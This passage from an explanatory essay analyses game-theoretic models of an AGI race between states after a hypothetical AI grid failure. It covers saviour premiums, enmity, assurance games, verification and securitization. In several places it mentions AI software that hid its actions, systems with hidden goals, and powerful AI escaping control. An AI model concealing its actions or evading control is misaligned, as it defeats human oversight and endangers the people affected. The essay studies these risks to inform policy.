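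Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and argues that smaller sums would still help. A state would forfeit its deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. But somebody has to hold the deposit and refuse to return it, and no authority has that power over both Washington and Beijing. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which competitors would use their gains from the race to pay for faster safety research, but it too depends on states choosing to join.

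### How haste changes the calculation

The example treats the minister's safety advantage as fixed, but in Tan's model the chance of safety depends on how long safety research lasts. That chance is 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent on the research and *λ* is how quickly it succeeds. Each additional month of research therefore raises the chance of safety by less than the month before.

Suppose the minister's laboratories need two years of safety research to reach 0.8. If they stop six months early to deploy before the rival, the formula gives them only 0.70, which makes them less safe than the rival at 0.75. The saviour premium becomes a penalty of 5, and the threshold rises to 21.4. Hurrying to use a safety advantage can destroy it, and premise 6 assumes this won't happen.

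The formula shows why the minister's advisers have to tell her whether the money and electricity in the first memorandum will shorten the safety work or only the rest of the project. It doesn't measure how fast safety research really proceeds, and a slower start or a sudden breakthrough would change the figures.

### If the rival might hold back

The follower in Tan's model always bears the consequences of a rival's deployment. He defends this assumption by saying that he is modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. He discusses work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, who instead let states choose at the start whether to cooperate. They find that a large enough risk can make cooperation stable. The minister's second memorandum concerns a case between these two, in which the race has begun but the rival might still stop.

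A small addition to the payoffs covers this possibility, though neither the addition nor the figures that follow from it appear in Tan's paper. In the extended model, the rival holds back with probability *q* if the minister waits, and joint restraint is worth 0 to each side because nobody wins the prize or suffers the catastrophe. The model also assumes that she arrives first if she deploys, that waiting carries no penalty, that restraint lasts once both sides adopt it, and that her choice doesn't affect *q*.

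If her estimates stay at 0.8 for her own side and 0.75 for the rival, and the prize is 7, deploying is worth 5.6 − 20 − 10, or −24.4, and following is worth −25. Under the original rule, she deploys. But waiting is now worth −25(1 − *q*), which is better than −24.4 once *q* exceeds 2.4 percent. The threshold is low because deploying risks a catastrophe to gain only 0.6 points over following, so even a small chance of avoiding the whole race is worth more.

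A larger prize changes the result. If the prize is 30, deploying is worth −6, and she should wait only if she thinks the rival is at least 76 percent likely to hold back. If the prize is above 37.5, deploying has a positive expected value and is better than waiting, even if the rival is certain to hold back.

The next table compares her position before the accident with the two ways she might interpret it.

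| The minister's estimates | Threshold if the rival is certain to deploy | *q* needed to justify waiting, prize of 7 | *q* needed to justify waiting, prize of 30 | Prize above which she deploys even if the rival is certain to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides 0.80 (before the accident) | 12.5 | none | 70% | 37.5 |
| Own side 0.80, rival 0.75 | 6.25 | 2.4% | 76% | 37.5 |
| Both sides 0.75 | 13.3 | none | 50% | 46.7 |

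She needs somewhat more trust in the rival's restraint before she will wait if she blames only the rival for the accident, and considerably less if she blames the technology. But the size of the prize has a much bigger effect than a five-point change in her opinion of the rival. An adviser who thinks AGI will bring world domination and one who expects an ordinary economic lead will disagree about what to do, however they interpret the accident.

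The necessary *q* also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If *D* were 1,000, the necessary *q* would fall from 76 to 26 percent at a prize of 30 but rise from 2.4 to 18 percent at a prize of 7. As *D* grows further, both figures approach 20 percent. This is because the minister sees a 25 percent risk if the rival deploys and a 20 percent risk if she does, so deploying removes a fifth of the danger. If she cared only about the catastrophe, she would prefer a better than one-in-five chance of removing all of it. If she also put the rival's risk at 50 percent, she would need a 60 percent chance of restraint.

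Without any safety gap, the necessary *q* would approach zero. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find that pausing is in each state's own interest if a loss of control would do enough damage. Gan reports a similar result from Fudenberg and Koh, whose model of two firms rules out perpetual racing when the risk is high.

Several of the assumptions could shift these figures:

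- If a rush by both sides gave each an even chance of arriving first, the necessary *q* would be about 1 percent at a prize of 7 and 61 percent at a prize of 30.
- If joint restraint cost each side 5, perhaps in lost economic growth, the figure at 30 would rise to 95 percent.
- If restraint were worth 5, perhaps because it allowed safer systems later, the figure would fall to 63 percent.

Assuming that the minister's choice has no effect on *q* probably favours deployment. She can raise *q* by approaching the rival before deciding, as the second memorandum proposes. An agreement that collapsed halfway would have the opposite effect, because the rival could use her pause to catch up.

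### When both sides believe themselves safer

The rival's officials may reach the opposite conclusion. They could blame the grid failure on the customers who installed the system badly, or point to an earlier accident in the minister's country. Suppose they give their own side 0.8 and hers 0.75. Each government is then willing to deploy for a prize of just 6.25, and at least one of them is wrong about which side is safer.

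Suppose both systems are in fact 0.8 safe and the prize is 7. The state that deploys has an expected payoff of −24.4, and the other has an expected payoff of −20. With accurate beliefs, neither would have wanted to deploy for a prize below 12.5, even if it was sure that the other was about to. Trying to prevent a nonexistent difference in safety leaves them with a combined expected loss of 44.4.

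They could still avoid this outcome. At a prize of 7, each prefers joint restraint, worth 0, to deploying, so each will hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The two states are in an assurance game for any prize between 6.25 and 37.5, and in a prisoner's dilemma above that. Before the accident, the assurance game began at 12.5. Each state's confidence in itself has lowered that threshold to 6.25, so distrust can now start a race for prizes that neither side previously thought worth the risk.

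Matters get worse when each side learns that the other considers itself the responsible actor. The minister may have hoped that the rival would be ashamed of the accident and slow down. If she learns that its officials see themselves this way, she has to lower *q*, and they have to lower theirs when they learn that she sees her own side the same way.

Tan says his formula expresses the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) developed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* for groups in which any member can act alone. For example, several well-meaning states might each be able to release a harmful technology, with each estimating the technology's value with some random error. The most optimistic state acts, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate instead of the average, and a larger group is more likely to contain a state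 whose estimate is badly wrong.

In the paper's illustration, the true value of acting is −1, and the errors in the decision-makers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single decision-maker would then wrongly act about 16 percent of the time. With two decision-makers, the chance that at least one acts is 29 percent, and with four it is about 50 percent, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

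Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. With the saviour premium, the minister instead thinks that deployment is better when her side does it. Her state can therefore be wrong about itself, and not only about the technology as in their model. But she may be right, since one side can be safer than the other.

The curse still gives her a reason to distrust her estimate. Two equally careful governments will each judge the gap between them with some error, and the one that deploys first is likely to be the one with the more flattering estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend correcting for this by requiring more than a barely positive estimate before acting. In a version of their model where the true values are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors, each of two decision-makers should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only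 if its estimate exceeds 1.

One of their historical examples involves fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium might set off an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after coming to believe he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether his disclosure was a mistake.

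*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, stresses a concession in the original paper that the historical record doesn't support a general rule of conformity. Some people who acted alone against the majority were right. The curse also works in reverse. Where everyone must agree, as in joint restraint between two states, a single overly pessimistic government can spoil the agreement. The minister should therefore be suspicious of her confidence that her side is safer, and also of too much certainty that the rival will cheat.

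### What enmity adds

An accident can also make the minister more averse to a rival winning, even safely. Tan's model has no separate term for this aversion, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) builds its model around it.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* now stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

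A team that slightly reduces its safety becomes more likely to win, but its AI is more likely to fail if it wins. The teams settle on the safety level where these effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, that level is *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When the formula gives more than 1, the teams are completely safe.

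With two teams and *μ* at 1, an enmity of 0.6 leads to a 17 percent risk of disaster. If an accident raised enmity to 0.8, the risk would be 37.5 percent, and at 1 it would be 50 percent. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model. Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams are safest when they don't know one another's capabilities or even their own. In the two-team example with maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent once the teams know both.

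The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability is directly relevant to Aschenbrenner's hope that a lead will allow caution. In that case, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.5 when enmity is 0.6, but only 0.375 when enmity is 0.8. If the accident makes the minister more afraid of a rival's victory, she needs a larger lead to be as careful as before.

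The accident could also lower enmity, which is defined here as how much worse the rival's success is than one's own, divided by how much worse a disaster is. Suppose a minister values her own success at 100, the rival's success at 40 and a disaster at 0. The rival's success is 60 points worse than her own and a disaster is 100 points worse, so her enmity is 0.6. If the accident frightens her so much that she values a disaster at −50, a disaster becomes 150 points worse and her enmity falls to 0.4. With two teams and *μ* at 1, the risk of disaster would then be zero. A bad accident will probably produce both anger at the rival, which raises enmity, and fear of the technology, which lowers it.

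*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) reaches the same conclusion about enmity in a model where two states learn over time. At each stage a state can wait, use a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1. Enmity doesn't always change the result, but whenever it does, it raises the risk of disaster.

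In the model, the state most likely to gamble is one that is behind but can still win. It may cut corners on safety if it cannot bear to lose, whereas a state that is hopelessly behind gives up and one that is level with its rival can take some care. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, a state that is behind but can still win can hold back once using its best version of the technology carries more than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. With greater enmity, the risk has to be higher before the states hold back. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the other side causes a disaster. This is much the same reasoning as the saviour premium, and here the leader is responding to a danger that its own lead helped to create.

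*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support. Participants in a simplified race tended to choose unsafe development when it gave them a chance to recover from a disadvantage, even at substantial risk to themselves. The finding comes from exploratory analyses, and how people play a game is weak evidence of how governments would act.

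Repairing the flaw that caused the accident may not reduce the overall risk. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a modest improvement in safety can lead states to use a powerful version they had considered too dangerous, which raises the overall risk. This is less likely when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be using their most powerful versions, and making those safer reduces the risk.

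Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, raises a problem for any state that expects to stay more careful than its rivals. In his model, several competitors field their own systems, and the least restrained system determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A competitor with tighter restrictions than the others is less likely to win and makes nobody safer, so it loosens them to match. In every stable outcome, all sides are equally reckless, at a level that depends on whoever values victory most. The minister's advantage over the rival would therefore disappear during the race, and so would the saviour premium.

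Polborn's result differs from Tan's because the two models assume different things about what happens after somebody wins. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the race, so a safer winner protects everyone from a careless follower, whereas in Polborn's the careless system remains in use alongside the careful one. The grid software resembles Polborn's case, since a better American or European AI system would not by itself have switched it off.

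If the accident forces the rival to withdraw its software for a few months, the minister's lead grows, as her advisers hoped. But the rival may now be a humiliated government with capable laboratories, some distance behind and unwilling to lose. Stafford and colleagues expect a state in that position to gamble. They suggest that other countries might make the world safer by helping such a laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up, though they think reducing enmity may work better than either. A lead of nine or ten months would probably leave the rival too close to give up.

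## The case for joint restraint after an accident

The advisers who wrote the minister's second memorandum can agree that the rival's developers were careless and still treat the hospital deaths as a warning about software that companies in her own country also make. No developer can yet guarantee that a powerful system won't hide what it is doing. If a much more capable one escaped control, it could harm both countries, whichever had built it. Each government would therefore gain if the other stopped its laboratories, and also if it stopped its own.

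It is dangerous to hurry a careless rival. If the minister announces a crash programme, the rival's developers will have even less time for the tests they were already skipping. An adviser who accepts premise 1 (the rival's conduct caused the accident) and premise 2 (it will be as careless again) can therefore favour restraint because the rival is careless, provided the rival's speed depends partly on the minister's.

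Racing would also hurt her own side's safety work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that a race doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it in their own work, before laboratories replaced it. Many of those researchers design tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a bad result is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind.

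### Why the reasons for racing may be reasons to stop

Katzke and Futerman begin by assuming, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, because China would be defenceless afterwards.

The United States could avoid this danger if Chinese leaders had not noticed how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but so much construction and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or Chinese leaders might hold back from attacking because they expected to win themselves. That would require a very close race, in which neither side had time to spare for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to allow six months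 of alignment research may also be long enough to provoke an attack.

The same assumptions make a loss of control more serious and more likely. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. The sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave researchers little chance to check whether their control methods still worked.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it alone, which makes the situation an assurance game. That conclusion depends on how likely governments think they are to lose control of it or be attacked. A leader who was 99 percent sure of keeping control and thought an attack improbable could accept both assumptions and still want to win. An accident matters to the argument because it gives such a leader a reason to doubt that confidence.

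### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's matrices

The popular case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma in which we would like to stop, but someone worse would then build the technology. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* paraphrases the case this way before disputing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that game and revise its payoffs three times. Each number is the payoff to one state, and only the order of the numbers matters.

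| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the danger | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to both the damage to safety research and dangers that alignment alone would not remove, such as a preventive war or the misuse of an obedient system by whoever controls it. The lower value doesn't change either state's decision, because racing still gets a state 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races.

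They then lower the value of racing alone, because a state might need to be many steps ahead to dominate a rival, and the rival could catch up by stealing its models. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the last revision produces an assurance game, by adding the benefits of working together on safety and of deterring a state from breaking away.

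An accident might have a larger effect than these steps suggest. A state that races alone can also lose control of its system, but the first revision lowers only the value of a mutual race. If both governments also lowered the value of racing alone, from 4 to 2, they would be in an assurance game even if joint restraint was still worth only 3.

### How an accident could change the game

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability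 *x*, less than one half. Both countries lose *c*, the expected harm from dangers such as misalignment, misuse and war, even if only one accelerates.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

If the result is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is negative, they are in an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues summarize this as a comparison between the risks and the first-mover advantage. The condition for an assurance game is easier to meet than their summary suggests. The danger only has to exceed a fraction of *A* − *B*, always less than half, because accelerating improves a country's odds of coming first but doesn't guarantee it.

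Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone raises the minister's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 20 points. Both governments estimated the shared loss at 10 points before the grid failure and 30 afterwards. The table gives the minister's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back, before the accident | Rival holds back, after the accident | Rival accelerates, before the accident | Rival accelerates, after the accident |
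|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister holds back | 60 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Minister accelerates | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

Before the accident, she does better by accelerating, whatever the rival does. Afterwards, she would lose 10 points by accelerating against a restrained rival, instead of gaining 10. Joint restraint is now stable, though so is a mutual race.

The change requires both governments to be frightened and each to know that the other is. If the rival's officials still put the cost at 10, they will accelerate whatever the minister does, and she will then accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they think cooperation needs "common knowledge" of the dangers.

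She also has to believe that her own acceleration is dangerous. If she blames the accident entirely on the rival's carelessness, she may put the cost of the rival's acceleration at 30 and leave her own at 10. Accelerating against a restrained rival then still gives her 70 rather than 60, so she is as tempted to do it as before. In this model, her two groups of advisers disagree about whether *c* has risen for her own side.

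*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, also finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

### When a pause serves each state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before states pause. In their May 2026 preprint, two states each either race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Pausing here means slower development with no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. For a government that considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction, *C* is therefore 0.

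Consider two equally capable states in a race whose outcome depends strongly on capability. The paper's formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

The lower threshold falls to about 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, or if the outcome is twice as uncertain. An accident could also lower the threshold, to about 0.6 if it led both governments to think that racing carried a 30 percent risk, although in the model a risk that high also comes with twice as much extra speed from racing.

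The conditions are harder to meet because the minister's companies are ahead. Suppose their lead is a third larger than the advantage a state gains by racing against one that pauses. Her government would then pause whatever the rival did once *C* exceeded about 1.4. The rival would keep racing until *C* exceeded 3.6, because cutting corners gives it its best chance to catch up. Between those values she pauses and the rival races, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". For both to pause, the accident has to frighten the rival considerably more than it has to frighten her, and in the grid example the rival is the government with a reason to play the accident down.

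Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the values that make a pause rational. They cite a 2023 open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, polls showing public fear of AI, and the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. This evidence shows that many people take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that any government rates the risk above the value of supremacy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) quotes the Trump administration as determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Two of the seven people who wrote the moratorium paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter and now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. The thresholds follow from the model's assumptions regardless of who wrote the paper, but the claim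 about where governments now stand relies much more on judgement.

### Has the race already begun?

Tan responds to the RAND model by arguing that the race is already under way, so a state has to take its rival's acceleration as given.

The two models give the same result if the rival accelerates. In the table, the minister then gains 20 points by accelerating too, both before and after the accident. The extra danger appears in both of her payoffs and cancels, as it does in Tan's model. The accident makes a difference only if the rival might hold back, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely that is.

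The rival's rapid AI development doesn't settle the question, because a government can fund laboratories for years and still stop before they build the most dangerous system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, Tan's default describes a possible future rather than the present.

In a second version of Abraham and colleagues' model, work is already under way and both countries keep investing. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns something from ordinary progress. Joint restraint can then be stable even when the final prize alone would tempt a country to accelerate, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development earns more in the meantime. Suppose, using the earlier pre-accident figures, that a careful country earns one point more per round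 than a country accelerating alone. If each country must keep the same strategy until AGI arrives, joint restraint is stable when the chance of AGI in each round is below about 9 percent.

Careful development may not pay better, since a company that releases its products sooner usually earns more. An accident could reverse this for a while if customers cancelled their contracts with careless suppliers. But an accident may also convince both governments that AGI is closer than they thought, which would make the prize for winning the race matter more relative to the income from ordinary progress.

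Tan's objection is strongest near the end of the race. If the rival has a finished system and is certain to deploy it, the minister can no longer prevent the catastrophe by waiting. Tan also expects inspections to slow a race during development but to become unstable once a state is close to a breakthrough. If he is right, the minister should approach the rival soon after the accident, while both sides still have several decisions to make.

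The danger can be a reason to pause even when the rival is certain to race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states will each pause against a racing rival if *C* is above 8.9. The state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of winning in that example, and its victory would be safe. If it raced too, its victory would also be dangerous. Tan's result excludes this effect because it requires a catastrophe to be equally likely whoever deploys first.

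### How much trust is enough

After the accident, both governments in the table prefer joint restraint to every other outcome, but they may still race. If the minister holds back and the rival accelerates, she gets 10 points, her worst result. With these payoffs, she should hold back only if she thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The rival's officials need the same confidence in her. If each side initially puts the other's chance of holding back at 50 percent, both will accelerate, and each will take the other's acceleration as proof that its suspicion was justified.

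The greater the danger, the less trust they need. The required probability is the gain from accelerating, here 20, divided by the shared loss. It would be 50 percent for a loss of 40 and 20 percent for a loss of 100. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms, and infer that even very imperfect inspections could be good enough.

Suppose inspectors would catch four out of five violations early enough for the minister to speed up again without any loss. Restraint would then make sense if she thought the rival at least 29 percent likely to comply. The rival would also be less tempted to cheat, because cheating would usually lead to a mutual race. Even with the payoffs from before the accident, cheating while the minister kept the agreement would bring it an average of 54 points, compared with 60 for complying. These figures depend on inspectors finding violations in time, and discovering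 a secret project a week before it succeeds would be too late to help her. A false alarm could also start the race that both sides wanted to avoid.

Verification would therefore have to show, some months in advance, that the rival was not preparing to build a system above the agreed limit. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that this looked feasible, since superintelligence would require enormous data centres that satellites could see. Outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could supply further evidence. They acknowledged that better algorithms, or spreading the training across many sites, could make a project harder to find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Satellites cannot show what the computers inside a data centre are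 doing.

Inspections can also expose military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating often do this. The problem is worst for technologies that have similar civilian and military uses and are present throughout the economy. Ordinary AI fits this description, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all of it to work. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because a project to build it would stand out and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. States could reduce the remaining risk to military secrets by keeping their largest training centres separate from the computers that run military systems.

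The grid software is hard to inspect. An agreement on superintelligence would not have prevented the hospital deaths, although the deaths might help bring one about. But the limited agreement partly answers the objection that a government cannot make promises about its companies' software if it cannot control it. Even if the rival cannot predict how a system will behave, it can usually say whether a company has permission to build a very large data centre.

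Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would add penalties for cheating, such as severe economic sanctions, but they admit that few concrete proposals are strong enough for stakes this high. Katzke and Futerman think penalties matter less, since in an assurance game a state that trusts its rival doesn't want to cheat. Because the minister can't be sure which game the rival's officials think they are in, there is reason to have both inspections and penalties.

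### Helping the rival become safer

The minister could also help the rival avoid the next accident. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has studied the sharing of nuclear safety technology between rivals, where a state faces a similar choice about whether to help make an enemy's weapons safer. For AI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several kinds of cooperation that don't depend on an agreed limit, including joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse. The minister's engineers might show the rival's developers how to detect a system that conceals its actions, or test the repaired grid software with them.

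Helping the rival with safety would weaken the case for racing. The minister's saviour premium came from her belief that the rival was five percentage points less likely to deploy safely. If her help closed that gap, the premium would disappear. She wouldn't have to slow her own companies or trust the rival's intentions beyond its wish not to kill its customers.

The rival might refuse help, because accepting it would mean admitting fault and letting foreign engineers examine its software. The help could also make the rival a stronger competitor, since a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes the system more useful, including to an army. By contrast, a lock that prevents an unauthorized launch doesn't make a nuclear weapon more powerful.

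Safety assistance can even make joint restraint harder to maintain. If it reduced the shared loss in the table from 30 to 15, each side would get 45 points from a mutual race instead of 30. But accelerating against a restrained rival would then be worth 65, more than the 60 from joint restraint, and the two governments would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. This risk is smaller if the minister limits the help to products already in use, such as grid software, and shares methods for controlling much stronger systems only under an agreement that also limits who may build them.

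## How security politics and public opinion can favour racing

The minister could accept the case for joint restraint and still be unable to act on it. Her cabinet has to approve the decision, her parliament has to fund it, and voters will eventually judge it. Most of these people will never read either memorandum. They will hear a few sentences about the accident from politicians, company heads and commentators. One school of thought in international relations holds that such sentences strongly influence what a government does next.

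### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they shifted their focus from security issues themselves to how people come to regard an issue as a matter of life and death. They called this process securitization and thought it could happen with economic or environmental questions as well as military ones.

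Securitization begins when a speaker with some authority, such as a president or a general, claims that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, usually the nation, and proposes a way to save it. If the audience agrees, the government can take measures that normal politics would have ruled out. Buzan and Wæver, in a later definition quoted by Stritzel (2007), call these "urgent and exceptional measures".

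The theory treats the speaker's claim as an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares it to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words changes the situation. But the claim has this effect only if the audience accepts it. Otherwise, the speaker has made just a "securitising move", according to another introduction from E-International Relations.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay that applies the theory to *Situational Awareness*, gives the example of a country that builds a coal power station near its border, and the pollution kills ten of its neighbour's citizens every year. Everyone would think it insane for the neighbour to bomb the power station. But if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option, so the number of deaths can't explain the difference.

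The grid failure killed eleven thousand people, but it resembles the power station more than the missile, because a product caused the harm and nobody intended it. A politician who wants emergency powers therefore has to make the accident seem more like an attack, perhaps by stressing that the rival's government approved the software and then denied the failure.

*Against Aschenbrenner* accepts that material facts make an issue easier or harder to securitize, but considers the social process decisive. That may overstate the role of the social process after an AI accident. If investigators find that the customers installed the software badly, a politician can't blame the rival for long. And a government that expects great military power from AI has a reason to hurry even before anyone publicly presents AI as a security issue. But the facts of an accident rarely determine the response by themselves,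 and the grid failure supports at least two accounts of what is in danger.

### One accident, two descriptions

| | "Their AI threatens our nation" | "AI threatens humanity" |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Head of government or security official | Scientists, or several governments together |
| Threat | The rival state and its careless developers | Powerful AI that no developer can reliably control |
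| Thing to be protected | The nation | Everyone, including the rival's citizens |
| Audience | The minister's own parliament and voters | The leaders of both competing powers |
| Exceptional measures | Emergency money, faster permits, fewer rules | A halt to the most dangerous projects, foreign inspectors |

Both descriptions fit what happened. The software came from the rival, and it also hid its actions in a way that software from the minister's own country might. But the first is much easier to act on. A head of government can address parliament the next morning, and parliament can approve the money within weeks. Acting on the second also requires the rival's leaders to agree, and companies in the minister's country would have to give something up from the start.

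The rival's leaders can also appeal to national survival, by telling their citizens that foreigners are exploiting a tragedy to hold the country back. Each government can then cite the other's statements as evidence for its own.

Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for cases where the thing to be protected is larger than a nation, though not necessarily all of humanity. In the Cold War it could be the West or socialism, and the resulting policies often looked just like those of national rivalry. *Against Aschenbrenner* finds the same pattern in Aschenbrenner's appeal to "the free world". It counts 31 mentions of national security and six of humanity in *Situational Awareness*. Of the seven uses of "existential", three are about a race with China and only one is clearly about the danger of AGI itself.

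Word counts are a crude measure, and Aschenbrenner does take the problem of controlling AI seriously. The essay has a more substantial objection to his plan to build a lead and then use it for safety, which is that governments don't usually slow down on an issue they have securitized. If leaders have told voters for years that the nation will not survive unless it comes first, they will find it hard to announce a six-month pause just before the finish. The officials who would have to propose the pause are also the ones who argued for speed. This is a problem for premise 6 (the extra speed does not use up our safety advantage) even when the lead is long. Amodei did move from seeking a lead to wanting to use it, but he runs a company and didn't need a parliament's consent.

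The minister could describe the accident less dramatically, as the result of a defective product. Governments deal with most technologies through standards, liability and expert regulators, without claiming that anyone's survival is at stake. She could order tests of all grid software, including her own companies', and support the victims' claims for compensation. This approach would suit the grid failure well, but it might do little about a race to superintelligence. *Against Aschenbrenner* warns that national securitization would endanger even these ordinary measures, because officials would come to see them as a distraction from winning.

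### Why great powers rarely act for humanity

Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, studied why states so often fail to protect humanity from threats that could destroy it. He died in March 2023, just after completing his doctoral thesis on the question. The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints his summary of the thesis.

Sears called the problem "macrosecuritization failure". Somebody with a reasonable claim to be heard warns that humanity is in danger and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to remove the danger. His summary names three cases:

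- the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, from 1942 to 1946
- the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, from 1968 to 1972
- artificial intelligence, from 2014 onwards

No world body has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity and act on it, so Sears concluded that the great powers decide the outcome. In each case, he found competing accounts of whether the nation or humanity needed protecting. The great powers can act together if they agree that humanity does, but if the national account prevails, each puts its own power first because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

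Sears thought the result depended on how stable the distribution of power was, which domestic groups could influence the government, and what leaders believed about the threat. A rival's AI accident could affect all of these. It might unsettle the balance of power by putting the rival's companies out of action for months. At home, it would give a new argument to companies and armed forces that already wanted more money for AI. It would probably also make leaders more afraid of both AI and the rival, and on Sears's account the outcome depends on which fear is greater.

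*Against Aschenbrenner* describes a wider set of ten cases in Sears's work, including nuclear winter, the ozone hole and the loss of biodiversity. It counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes, so the great powers don't always fail. Experts helped bring about some of these successes by persuading governments that they all shared the danger. Atomic scientists tried the same in the 1940s but lost to people who saw the bomb as a national weapon.

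The successes may not carry over to AI. No state expected to dominate the world with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and there was no single rival to blame. Advanced AI looks more like atomic energy because it could provide military power. If one country plainly caused an AI accident, the situation would resemble the ozone case even less.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, they write that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They consider the existing explanations disparate and ad hoc, and look for a better one in how people think about time, because a warning about humanity's survival implies that humanity's time may run out.

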